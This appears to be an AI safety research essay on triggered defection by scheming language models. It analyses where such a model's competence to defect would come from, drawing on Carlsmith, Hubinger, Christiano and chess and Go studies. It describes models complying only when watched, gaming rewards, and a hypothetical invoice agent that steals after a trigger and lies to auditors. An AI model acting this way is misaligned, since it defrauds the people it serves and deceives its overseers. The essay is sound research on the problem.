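# Where the competence of a triggered defection comes from

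## What must a model do for a triggered defection to succeed?

In AI safety research, a schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later for a goal of its own. Some accounts of scheming describe a model that works just as an aligned one would, meaning a model with the aims its developers intended, until a certain feature, called the trigger, appears in its input. From then on it acts against its overseers' interests, and this action is the defection. The defection matters only if the model is good at carrying it out. Developers correct the defections they catch in training, so the model will have had little practice, and its competence must come mostly from something else.

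### How training leaves motives open

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict text. The network guesses the next word of a passage, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Then developers train it to answer people's questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes the first dangerous AI as going through these stages in the same order as any other.

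In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and receives a score. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, breaks this process into steps. The developers collect information about what the model did, and a person, another model or an automatic check evaluates it. The evaluation yields a reward, which the algorithm uses to update the weights so that highly rewarded actions become more likely.

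Training rewards a model for what it does, and several motives can lead to the same action. Carlsmith compares models to engineers. One cares about making good widgets, while another wants good performance reviews because they bring a raise and eventually a nicer house. A schemer is like the second engineer, but seeks power instead of a raise. Carlsmith gave a subjective probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would turn a capable, goal-directed model into a schemer.

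Reward can fail to determine whether a model will comply when unwatched. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents and then example episodes to give Kimi K2.6, an existing language model, knowledge of how oversight works and the goal of helping as many people as possible over time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in three simulated workplaces, each with a company rule that made the model less helpful. In one, a sales agent had to recommend the paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. Every training episode contained signs of monitoring, so complying always and complying only when watched earned the same reward. The gap between compliance with and without a monitor grew from 1–18% before reinforcement learning to 43–95% after it, depending on the workplace. A control model without the implanted goal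 developed no such gap in two workplaces, and its smaller gap in the third came from rule-following. The implanted traits were therefore necessary for the effect.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues call a model a schemer if it behaves as intended when it believes it is in training or under evaluation, and pursues its own goals otherwise. Their definition therefore already includes defection. The definition at the head of this section, which follows Carlsmith, covers only why a model behaves well in training, so a schemer in that sense may never defect. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* gives a tentative guess that about 60% of models that scheme in training would never take substantial action to gain power over their developers.

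### An aligned policy plus a trigger

A policy is the rule by which a model turns each input into an action. "An aligned policy plus a trigger" matches an aligned model's policy on every input without the trigger and departs from it when the trigger is present. Before the trigger appears, the model need not spend any computation on power or deception. This would avoid the drain on its tasks that Carlsmith argues constant scheming causes.

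A model with an aligned policy and a trigger fits awkwardly with Carlsmith's picture of a schemer. He holds that a schemer's good behaviour cannot be fully hard-coded, because it has to depend on a calculation that behaving well leads to power, and the model has to be ready to abandon it when the time comes. A trigger replaces that repeated calculation with a standing condition. Carlsmith allows that a model might store the conclusion "do well in training" and reuse it, but he adds that training might then fix the conclusion in place and discard the goal that produced it. Only the good behaviour would remain, and the model would not defect. So a model with a trigger has to keep more than good habits, and the dispute is about how much more it has to keep.

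Suppose an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, pays a company's invoices. It checks each invoice against the company's orders, pays the ones that match and answers questions from staff. It does this well for months. Then a notice circulates that the finance director has left. The notice is the trigger, and the agent starts a payment to an outside account, though the company owes the account holder nothing. Unexpectedly, the bank now asks for a second approval, and an auditor writes to ask what the payment is for.

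For a triggered defection to succeed, the model has to recognise the trigger, change its behaviour and carry out the defection. This last part, called execution, covers everything the model does after the trigger, including choosing steps, adapting to surprises and answering questions.

**Recognising the trigger** can be trivial. The invoice agent reads notices all day, and one about the finance director is no harder to understand than the rest. In the experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, a file in the working environment showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. Carlsmith mentions an example from the researcher Paul Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. A model could wait for the factors to appear and check them with one multiplication.

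Recognising the trigger is hard when it is a real opportunity to succeed, because the model then has to judge its situation. Carlsmith likens this to picking the moment for a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep staging false opportunities. According to Redwood Research, reinforcement learning does not directly reward the ability to choose good moments, so that ability would have to generalise from other things the model learned. Training could even remove the ability, because a model that only faced the question "am I in training?" during training may learn to answer yes everywhere. A fixed cue such as the notice avoids this difficulty, but it may arrive when the defection has no chance of success, or never arrive at all.

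Carlsmith describes a toy picture in which a model has a general "goal-achieving engine" and a slot that points to one of the concepts it already knows. He uses the picture to compare how simple different goals are, but it also applies to a trigger that switches a model's goal. Suppose a model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty binary digits are enough to give each concept its own address. At one parameter per digit, pointing to a different goal takes at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. On this picture, the invoice agent could change sides with very few extra parameters.

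Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on the picture of a model's skills as separate from its values, because the two may be entangled in real models. Imagine two equally able people working on a factory farm, one an animal lover who wants to earn money for animal charities and the other a man who simply enjoys the work. The animal lover will probably do the job worse, since his compassion affects everything he does. An invoice agent's skill at spotting false invoices might be tied in the same way to a habit of reporting them, and a new goal would not remove the habit. Changing course is therefore easy only to the extent that a model's skills are separate from its values.

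Researchers have already trained models to change their behaviour when they recognise a trigger. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites "sleeper agents" and "password-locked models", which behave well or badly depending on a feature of the input. Simple probes of the network's internal activity can detect sleeper agents, and ordinary further training has removed the planted behaviour from some smaller ones. Redwood Research suggests that such models may be "shallow" compared with real schemers. These trained models are good evidence that developers can easily make a model switch behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how skilfully a model would act after switching, because the developers chose the bad behaviour and trained it in.

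**Execution.** How hard a defection is to carry out depends heavily on how much people can still do in response. Some defections take hardly any skill. When the sales agent in the experiment went unwatched, it broke the company rule by recommending the free plan, which any competent sales assistant can do. The invoice agent has a harder job because its overseers are still in place after the payment. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast with a spy in the Manhattan Project, who can pass for loyal by acting like any loyal employee. Once he starts sabotaging the work, he has much more to hide, and he must cover his tracks, produce excuses and keep his story consistent under questioning. But after a complete and successful escape from human control, a model would not have to explain itself to anyone.

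### Compiled behaviour and live reasoning

A model can respond to that push in two broad ways. One is compiled behaviour, a response fixed by training that the model produces without weighing its consequences at run time. The other is live reasoning, in which the model chooses its actions at run time by predicting their consequences and comparing them with a goal. *New report*, Carlsmith's summary of his work, assumes this kind of ability from the outset. The AIs it discusses use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.

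People use both compiled behaviour and explicit reasoning. Carlsmith's example is a bond trader whose rules of thumb work better in the bond market than careful thought about every trade would, but would work badly in cryptocurrency. Pressure to act fast in a narrow range of situations favours rules of this kind, while pressure to cope with many different situations favours explicit reasoning. Compiled behaviour may be more skilful than explicit reasoning within the range of situations that shaped it, but it is weak outside that range.

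Mitrani Hadida and colleagues recorded what looks like live reasoning. In one sales episode before reinforcement learning, the model wrote that the free plan suited the customer, a nonprofit. It also wrote that a reviewer was watching and that breaking the rule could take the system out of service, leaving later visitors without help. It then weighed that loss against the harm of overcharging this customer. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote about oversight in 92–100% of the cases in which it complied under monitoring. But this reasoning was about whether to obey. It cannot show how well the model would reason through a difficult defection, because the experiment did not require one.

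The line between the two is blurred in practice. The invoice agent might answer the auditor in its usual polite tone out of habit, and reason only about what to claim. For the defection, it matters most whether habit also covers the steps it needs to succeed.

### Where the competence could come from

The competence could come from a stored routine, a sequence of responses prepared in training that begins at the trigger. The payment may then go smoothly, because the routine contains it. When the bank asks for a second approval, the agent has no prepared response. It might resubmit the payment, stop, or fall back on its ordinary conduct and refer the request to a manager, which would reveal the payment. It might give the auditor a stock answer that the company's records contradict. A longer routine could include a response to the bank's request, but the agent would then fail at the next unforeseen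 event. If this account is right, the agent will be competent until events go beyond what training prepared it for, and then its competence will drop sharply.

Another possibility is that the agent uses shared competence, the general skills and knowledge it also uses in its ordinary work. An agent that deals with approvals and queries every week knows what the bank checks and what auditors ask. If its goal changed, it would plan around the second approval, or drop the payment if the risk had grown too large, and it would try to give the auditor an account that agreed with the records. Its defection should have the same strengths and weaknesses as its honest work. For example, an agent that muddles its explanations of legitimate payments would also muddle its explanation of this one.

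The invoice agent may well be somewhat worse at lying than at telling the truth. Carlsmith points out that an innocent person asked about the night of a murder can simply remember where he was, whereas the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent. When an auditor writes, the agent can normally rely on the facts, but to lie it has to work out which facts the auditor can check and make its story fit them.

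The competence could also belong to a hidden agent, meaning a stored misaligned goal and the ability to plan for it, both present but inactive before the trigger. If that ability has machinery separate from the skills behind the daily work, the model will still handle the bank and the auditor by live reasoning, as it would with shared competence. A single successful answer to the auditor could not distinguish separate machinery from shared competence, but comparing the defection with ordinary work would. Separate machinery might handle auditors better or worse than the model's record of honest work suggests. And if developers could remove the model's bookkeeping skill, a defection with separate machinery would still work, while one that relied on shared competence would get worse along with the ordinary work.

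The first question is whether execution can be compiled, at least far enough to get past surprises like the bank's and the auditor's. If it cannot, the model has to reason toward a goal that its overseers do not share, and the second question is whether it contained a hidden agent before the trigger arrived. The invoice agent could already plan before the finance director left, since it did so every working day. It is unclear whether it also had the goal by then, and whether the goal and the planning ability were connected closely enough to count as an agent.

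## Why expect an aligned policy with a trigger instead of constant scheming?

A constant schemer has to think about its own strategy while it does its job. If the invoice agent were one, it would work out with every invoice why honest work served its plans and whether to steal now. Carlsmith's speed argument is that this extra reasoning uses computation the model could have spent on its task, so training may select against schemers. A model that behaves well without such reasoning until a trigger appears would avoid most of that extra computation. So if a model is going to turn on its overseers at all, the speed argument gives some reason to expect an aligned policy with a trigger rather than constant scheming.

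### What a constant schemer has to work out

Carlsmith lists three kinds of extra reasoning. A schemer has to decide to do well in training because it concludes that high reward now will help it get something it wants later. It has to check whether it has a real opportunity to escape or take power. It may also engage in what he calls early undermining, which is harmful action while people still control it, such as hiding weaknesses in the code it writes or deliberately doing poor work on safety research.

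He thinks deciding to perform well probably takes little thought. The model only has to notice that its goal will fare better if it avoids modification and gains power later, and that performing well helps with both. Checking for opportunities to defect looks harder, at least for models only somewhat more capable than people, because developers can set traps. A model that checks too much neglects its task and loses reward. A model that is too cautious about defecting gives developers more time to make AI safe, perhaps with its own help.

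Early undermining takes the most effort, because the model has to do harm and also avoid being caught. Carlsmith compares deception to the party game Werewolf. A werewolf has to imagine what an honest villager would conclude while pursuing a different aim, whereas a villager only has to reason about who is lying. An adult playing against children would still find this easy, so the effort depends on how far the model outclasses its overseers.

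The invoice agent's theft counts as early undermining because the company still controls the agent when the auditor writes. Carrying out the theft therefore involves the most demanding reasoning on Carlsmith's list, and it matters a lot whether the agent has to do any of that reasoning during training.

Constant scheming may also make a model less skilled at its task. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for money to spend on making paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the enthusiast, who has many small tastes and rules of thumb about bricks, to be the better stacker, but he calls the argument speculative and gives it little weight. A model with an aligned policy could keep the enthusiast's habits until the trigger, so the argument also slightly favours a trigger over constant scheming.

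### Ten steps out of ten thousand

A possible advantage of scheming is that the model's goal can be simpler. Many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training could produce one that takes very little space to represent. An aligned model needs a particular goal, such as honesty, however complicated that goal is. Carlsmith compares this advantage with scheming's speed disadvantage.

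He supposes a network that passes each input once through 1,000 layers, in fewer than 10,000 serial steps (steps that must happen one after another). If the model needs at least ten of these steps to decide to do well in training, and starts on its task only after deciding, the decision takes up at least 0.1% of the serial computation. He also assumes that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Even a schemer that saved all of these would save only 0.0001% of its parameters.

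One percentage is a share of parameters and the other a share of computation, so the comparison depends on how strongly training favors saving each. For the simpler goal to win, saving a given share of the parameters would have to matter more than 1,000 times as much as saving the same share of the computation. Carlsmith finds it strange to expect this without further argument. On his lower estimate, the simpler goal saves only about 100 parameters, and the ratio would have to exceed ten million.

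He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". It assumes that the model finishes deciding before it starts work, but a network might do some of this reasoning in parallel with the task, which would shorten the delay. The calculation also assumes that the model decides afresh on every input. A model with memory could decide once and look up the result later, although the stored result would take up space, much as a more complicated goal does.

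Written reasoning changes the figures too. Suppose a model writes 1,000 words before it answers and runs the whole network once for each word. At 10,000 steps per run, that makes ten million steps. If the model decides only once to do well, and deciding takes ten steps, the decision uses 0.0001% of the computation, which is no larger a percentage than the saving in parameters. This extension is an inference from Carlsmith's numbers, but it shows how strongly his result depends on the model thinking briefly and starting from nothing each time.

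Carlsmith also raises a caveat about slack, meaning how loosely training selects among models that perform almost equally well. Other factors, such as how much room the model has for written reasoning or how early the developers stop training, could easily outweigh a difference of 0.1%. Roger (2025), in *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, guesses that speed costs do not matter for systems like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason in writing through reinforcement learning. Carlsmith still thinks the speed cost of scheming outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but he finds neither consideration very strong. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that training would prevent scheming, though somewhat better evidence about which parts of scheming a model would benefit most from dropping.

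### Storing the conclusion

Carlsmith says in a footnote that "do well in training" is a good conclusion for a model to cache, or store, because it is right on every training input. The answer to "is this the time to escape?" is harder to cache because it changes with the circumstances, so the model might have to keep checking.

One problem with caching is that the stored conclusion may take up the same sort of space in the weights as a goal does. Another is that training might keep the conclusion and discard the goal, leaving an invoice agent that simply pays invoices correctly. Carlsmith adds that a schemer does not have to cache anything, since it could work out the conclusion again each time it needs it. This would keep the goal in use but be slower.

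Even a goal that survives might change. Carlsmith reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that many different goals would lead a schemer to the same good behaviour in training, so its goal might "float around" among them as training continues. The objection concerns schemers in general, but it should apply at least as strongly to a goal that the model never consults before the trigger.

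A schemer can store "do well" as a habit, but its repeated judgement about opportunities to defect is hard to cache. A trigger replaces that judgement with a check for one fixed cue, which leaves an aligned policy plus a trigger. This last step is an inference from Carlsmith's footnote, and it leaves open how the model would keep a goal, or anything else, for use after the cue.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) writes out a design of this kind as a short program and compares it with two others. All three programs search for the best action, but they differ in how they choose what to aim for:

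- The honest program finds a goal that fits its current task and pursues it.
- The simple deceptive program starts with a simple goal of its own. On every task, it has to work out that passing training will help, and then what the task requires.
- The fast deceptive program checks whether it has left training, for instance by looking for the factors of RSA-2048. If it has not, it pursues the same goal as the honest program. If it has, it switches to its own goal and uses the same search procedure to pursue it.

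The fast deceptive program is an aligned policy with a trigger. It is much faster than the simple deceptive program because it does not have to re-derive its reason for behaving well. But it is slightly slower and longer than the honest program, since it contains a check and a second goal. The post concludes that a preference for speed and simplicity would not by itself produce such a program, although one could still arise from the order in which a model learns things. For example, a model might acquire a misaligned goal before it understands that it is in training.

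The speed argument favors a trigger only over constant scheming. It does not explain why training would produce a trigger instead of an honest model, but the honest model's advantage is so small that a little slack might be enough for a trigger to survive.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) argues that if a deceptive model can cache what its developers want, deception slows it only by the time it takes to look that up. A model with good memory might then scheme constantly with little slowdown, which would weaken the case for a trigger.

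### Christiano's minimal circuits and Hubinger's reply

Paul Christiano raised an earlier form of the idea in 2018 in terms of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations such as AND and NOT. He asked whether a minimal circuit, the smallest one that solves a given problem, could be a "daemon", his term for a reasoner with its own aims that solves the problem because doing so happens to serve them.

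Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could not contain a daemon. Suppose a daemon uses complicated reasoning to answer the question "Should I predict well?" A smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and start from the answer "yes". It would solve the problem equally well, and it could never decide to stop. He did not have a proof, partly because a daemon's reasoning might be so scrambled into the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure could find and remove it.

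In Christiano's version, cutting out the reasoning makes the circuit safe. A trigger would make it dangerous again, but a minimal circuit should not check for a trigger that never appears in the problem, because the circuit would be smaller without the check. An aligned policy with a trigger therefore requires a training process that falls short of Christiano's ideal. Real training does fall short, but we can't infer from the ideal how much unnecessary machinery would survive.

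Hubinger (2019) replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even a minimal circuit could behave deceptively. He agreed that a deceptive model loses time by checking whether it is out of training. His counterexample uses problems that a circuit solves fastest by learning, such as classifying an image using labelled examples that change each time. A circuit could store the answers, but the store would grow with every new case. At some point it would be more efficient to include a learning procedure, which searches for a program that fits the examples and then runs it.

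The fastest search may find a simple program that is easy to reach instead of the fastest program. Hubinger thinks the simplest program for a sufficiently complex task is unlikely to be aligned, because most simple goals are not. He then combines many such tasks into one large task, whose minimal circuit has to use the same search procedure. If the search produces a deceptive program for even one of the smaller tasks, the minimal circuit will behave deceptively on that task.

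The proof assumes that learning is the fastest way to solve some natural set of tasks and that this learning sometimes produces a deceptive program. One commenter objected that pressure for speed should also replace the search with the answer it would have found. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where he would expect a step-by-step search to beat a table of stored answers because there are so many such functions. The first commenter accepted that a table would not work for infinitely many inputs, but still expected well-chosen direct rules to be faster than learning. Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no property specific to deception and shows two open problems to be equivalent without solving either.

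Hubinger's counterexample shows that a preference for fast circuits need not carry over to the programs those circuits find while they run, though it does not show that deceptive minimal circuits exist. A model with a trigger avoids the pressure for speed more simply, by doing its slow reasoning only after training.

### Reasoning after the trigger costs nothing in training

*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* describes the hope that a strong preference for speed might "squeeze out" deceptive reasoning. This hope rests on the assumption that the reasoning has to run alongside the task. In a model with a trigger, only the check for the trigger has to run alongside the task.

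Suppose the check takes *c* steps on every input, the reasoning after the trigger takes *D* steps, and the trigger appears in a share *p* of the training inputs. The average speed cost during training is then

*c* + *pD*.

If the trigger never appears in training, *p* is zero and *D* drops out. The invoice agent could then spend ten steps or ten million on its theft without adding any steps in training. If the trigger appeared in one training input in a thousand and the reasoning took 10,000 steps, it would add an average of ten steps per input, as many as Carlsmith allows for the decision to do well in training. The model would also risk losing reward for the defection itself, which would probably matter much more than the extra steps.

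This formula is an inference, but it follows from Hubinger's distinction between two measures of speed: the average number of steps a program takes on a particular distribution of inputs, and the largest number it takes on any input. The second measure would count the reasoning after the trigger. Ordinary training updates the weights using only the training inputs, so it cannot apply this measure. The same argument holds for a network with a fixed number of layers. Such a network does the same amount of computation on every input, so a speed penalty depends on what the layers are used for. They can all be used for invoices during training and for the theft after the trigger.

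The model could postpone its judgement about opportunities in the same way. The notice about the finance director could prompt the agent to reason about whether the theft would succeed, rather than to make the payment at once. If no such notice appeared in training, this reasoning would have put the model at no disadvantage there either. A fixed cue would then be less crude than it first seems, because the model could still decide that the moment was wrong, though it would miss any opportunity that came without the cue.

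Developers can try to raise the speed cost. Carlsmith mentions putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in writing people can read, and setting traps that take more thought to detect. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests starting with very little computation per action and adding more only until the model performs well. If the formula is right, time pressure in training discourages constant scheming but doesn't affect reasoning that starts only after an unseen trigger. Traps would work better against a trigger, but only if they happened to contain it. A fake notice that the finance director had left would make the invoice agent do its extra reasoning during training, where the developers could catch the theft.

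Reasoning after the trigger may still require extra parameters, since Carlsmith notes that a schemer's extra reasoning may need its own machinery in the weights. A compiled routine for paying the outside account and answering the auditor would take up space throughout training, even though it never ran. Live reasoning would need much less additional space if it used skills the agent already has for its ordinary work.

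None of this explains why the model would carry out the defection competently. In Christiano's argument, the model drops its reasoning about whether to do the task well, which a single stored answer can replace. The invoice agent can pay honest invoices for years without considering why it should. But to get past the bank's second approval, it has to work out how to complete a payment that the company does not owe, and the stored answer "do well in training" doesn't help with that. Training did not penalise the agent for reasoning about the theft after the notice, but it did not improve that reasoning either. Whether training could still produce a competent defection is a separate question.

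## Can a competent defection be stored in advance?

A model learns a skilful response because training repeatedly puts it in situations that call for that response and corrects it when it does badly. If the model never attempted a defection in training, it is hard to see how a skilful one could already be stored in its weights.

### What training improves

Training lowers a quantity called the expected loss. In its simplest form,

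*L*(*θ*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) · *ℓ*(*θ*, *x*).

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights and *x* for a situation the model might face. The loss *ℓ*(*θ*, *x*) measures how badly a model with those weights responds to *x*, and *p*(*x*) is how often *x* comes up in training. The expected loss is an average over the training distribution (the range of situations in which training corrects the model), weighted so that common situations count for more than rare ones.

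Training adjusts the weights to lower this average. If the notice about the finance director never appears in training, its *p*(*x*) is zero and its term drops out of the sum. An agent that would answer the auditor brilliantly after the notice then has the same expected loss as one that would answer with gibberish. Training therefore applies no speed penalty to the agent's theft, but it also gives the agent no practice at it.

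Training still shapes the agent's behaviour after the notice, because the same weights produce its responses to every input. A change that helps with ordinary invoices also alters what it would do after the notice. This generalisation can carry over a lot of skill, but it is skill at the things training rewarded, and training never tests how well that skill serves a theft.

In reinforcement learning, the situations a model meets also depend on its own actions. An auditor asks about a false payment only after somebody has made one, so an agent that never stole in training would never have to lie about a theft, even to a perfectly simulated auditor. Training therefore doesn't directly teach a model the skills for a defection it never practised.

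### When the defection does occur in training

This argument fails if the defection, or something close to it, comes up in training. An attacker who can alter the training data could insert the notice and reward the theft. He could also simulate the bank and the auditor and train the agent until it got past both. The agent might then be very good at stealing for the same reason it is good at paying invoices. Its competence would come from the attacker's preparation, and it would be most reliable against the kinds of reply he simulated.

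Training could also reward misbehaviour by accident. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a study of attacks on models that several parties train together, points out that giving a whole answer one score reinforces everything in it, including any misbehaviour planted there. This should also reinforce misbehaviour that the model came up with itself. Suppose the developers score the invoice agent on how quickly it closes auditors' queries. An agent that closed them with plausible made-up answers would score well and would practise the hardest part of the later theft.

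However, that agent would already be deceiving auditors during training without seeing any notice, so it would not have an aligned policy plus a trigger. Its developers would have many chances to catch it. It would also have practiced only what earned the score. Inventing a reference number to close a query is useful practice for theft, but it does not teach the agent how to get a second approval from the bank.

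A third possibility is that the model reasons its way to a plan during training and stores the result. Game-playing programs do something similar on a huge scale. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, chooses its moves in training by tree search, examining many possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that KataGo then trains its network to predict the outcome of the search. The network learns to produce a move immediately that originally took a long calculation to find.

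The invoice agent might likewise work out in training how to deceive an auditor and keep the answer, much as Carlsmith's schemer might cache "do well in training". But KataGo's developer designed its training to store the results of search. The agent's training would store a plan for a future theft only as a side effect, because the plan makes no difference to how the agent handles today's invoices. Making the plan would also take computation away from the task, which a trigger was supposed to avoid, and the plan would be no better than the agent's foresight.

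### Counting the paths

Suppose the theft has ten decision points, and at each one the bank, the auditor or the staff can reply in five ways. The theft can then unfold along 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 paths, so a routine that stored a complete script for each path would need almost ten million scripts.

A routine could also cover most replies and fail on the rest. If it handles each step 90% of the time, it finishes ten steps about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>) and fifty steps only 0.5% of the time. To have an even chance of finishing fifty steps, it would have to handle each one about 98.6% of the time.

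These figures apply if the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the theft. If the agent could repair half its mistakes, its success rate per step would rise to 95%, and it would finish ten steps about 60% of the time instead of 35%. It would still fail a fifty-step theft more than nine times out of ten.

If mistakes are not independent, the routine could do better or worse. In an extreme case, it might suit nine companies in ten perfectly and fail at once in the tenth, so it would succeed 90% of the time however long the theft was. But one mistake may also lead the agent into situations even less like its training, where further mistakes are more likely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes this problem in chess networks that learn from games played with search. When such a network plays without search, it is weaker than the players it learned from, so it reaches different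 positions from the ones in its training data.

General heuristics are the strongest objection to the counting argument. If the right response depends only on the decision point and the latest reply, the routine needs 5 × 10 = 50 responses instead of ten million scripts. A rule such as "when someone asks for a document, send the one that matches the payment" might cover dozens of replies. Lying makes such rules harder to use, because what the agent can safely tell the auditor depends on what it has already told the bank. Still, the number of paths alone rules out only a routine that treats every path separately.

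### A table for everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose every reply is stored in advance. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour with one party always replying sensibly. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same for each later sentence.

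The machine would hold a sensible conversation on any subject, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began. Block used the machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, calls his argument unsound. That dispute doesn't matter here, because a routine's chances of success don't depend on whether anyone would call it intelligent.

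Block considers the objection that the machine would be impossibly large. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. He also suggests storing the conversations as a branching tree, so that those with the same opening share it, but he accepts that such tricks only delay the point at which the machine becomes too large.

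Another objection is that the machine could not discuss events that happened after its programmers finished. Block answers that a person can be intelligent without knowing the news. That is a fair defence of the machine's intelligence, but it would not help the invoice agent. If the auditor asked about an approval from last Tuesday, a script stored before then could not contain the details.

Computer science has a more general form of the same trade-off. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, note that a giant table of answers can replace a long chain of computation, but only if its size grows exponentially with the size of the input. For this reason they exclude such tables from their measure of how much unwritten reasoning a model can do. A table covering every combination of fifty yes-or-no facts would need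 2<sup>50</sup> entries, over a thousand times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

So a model cannot store a separate answer to everything that might happen during a long defection. If the right answers follow patterns, a neural network can instead store the patterns and apply them to cases it has never seen. How far this works is partly a question for experiments, and researchers have studied it most closely in board games.

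### Strong chess without search

Chess gives the best case for stored competence. Chess programs traditionally play well by searching through possible continuations before each move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of this ability a network could learn in advance. They took the positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

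They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. It plays by scoring each legal move and picking the best, without searching further. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, and it solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so the network was not just looking up positions from training.

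The network's rating was only 2299 against other programs, while the version of Stockfish it learned from scored 2713. Ruoss and colleagues give several possible reasons why the network's rating differs against humans and programs, including differences between the two groups of players and occasional tactical mistakes that programs punish more severely.

Ruoss and colleagues also describe a weakness that could matter for a defection. When the network is winning easily, it may rate several moves as equally good. It keeps no record of its plan, so it may switch between winning plans and never finish the game. The longer this goes on, the more likely it is to make a mistake. To fix this, they let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. A stored routine for theft could have the same problem, with steps that are each reasonable but don't follow a single plan.

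Later networks also play well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level without search. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a 191-million-parameter network that learned from Leela.

However, some of what these networks do may not be stored behaviour. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found signs that a Leela network considers future moves internally, and suggested that the network of Ruoss and colleagues may do so too. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that a Leela network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. So part of what looks like storage may be quick reasoning at run time. The chess networks show that a network can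 play very well without a separate search program, but not that it can do so from stored behaviour alone.

### Unfamiliar positions

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how such skill holds up outside its training. They trained a similar but weaker network to copy Stockfish's best move, but first removed from the training data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side of the board and become another piece, such as a board with three white queens. In the formula, this sets *p*(*x*) to zero for those positions.

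The network had learned the rules well enough to make a legal move on about 97% of the boards with extra pieces, but it was worse at choosing good moves on them. It matched Stockfish's first choice on 30% of these boards, compared with 56% of ordinary ones. A missed match isn't necessarily a mistake, since several moves can be equally good. But the network's move was also among Stockfish's ten best on only 43% of these boards, compared with 94% of ordinary ones.

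The drop depended a lot on the kind of position. In puzzles that usually had only one good move, the network scored 68% on the unfamiliar boards and 71% on the ordinary ones. When Mészáros and colleagues filled boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90% of the network's moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The invoice agent might fail in the same way after the notice. It could still write polite emails and fill in forms correctly while making much worse choices about what to claim and whom to contact.

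Go provides a harsher test because researchers trained opponents specifically to find a program's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' opponent beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though human amateurs could beat that opponent. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger an amateur would notice. The opponent won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

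Live reasoning may not fix every gap in stored knowledge, as KataGo's failure under search shows. KataGo's search uses its network to propose moves and evaluate positions, so the network's blind spot can mislead the search as well. Similarly, an invoice agent that reasoned carefully about the auditor could still fail if it misunderstood what auditors check.

Extra practice only partly helped KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the attacker. The final version won nearly all its games against the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81% of games against it with another form of the ring trick. People hardly notice the difference between the forms, but KataGo's defence against one did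 not carry over well to the next.

Neither the bank nor the auditor would have spent months practising against copies of the invoice agent, so the Go results probably exaggerate how easily a defection would fail. The chess experiment is closer to the ordinary case, in which a situation is merely new. In both games, though, a network could play extremely well on average and still do badly in situations missing from its training.

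### What a defection lacks

Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on scores from the chess engine Stockfish for every legal move in hundreds of millions of positions. Stockfish could supply these scores because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. New games also resemble old ones closely enough that patterns learned from the old games remain useful.

A defection that never occurs in training has no such scores. No engine like Stockfish rates the agent's lies to the auditor, and there is no fixed list of questions the auditor might ask.

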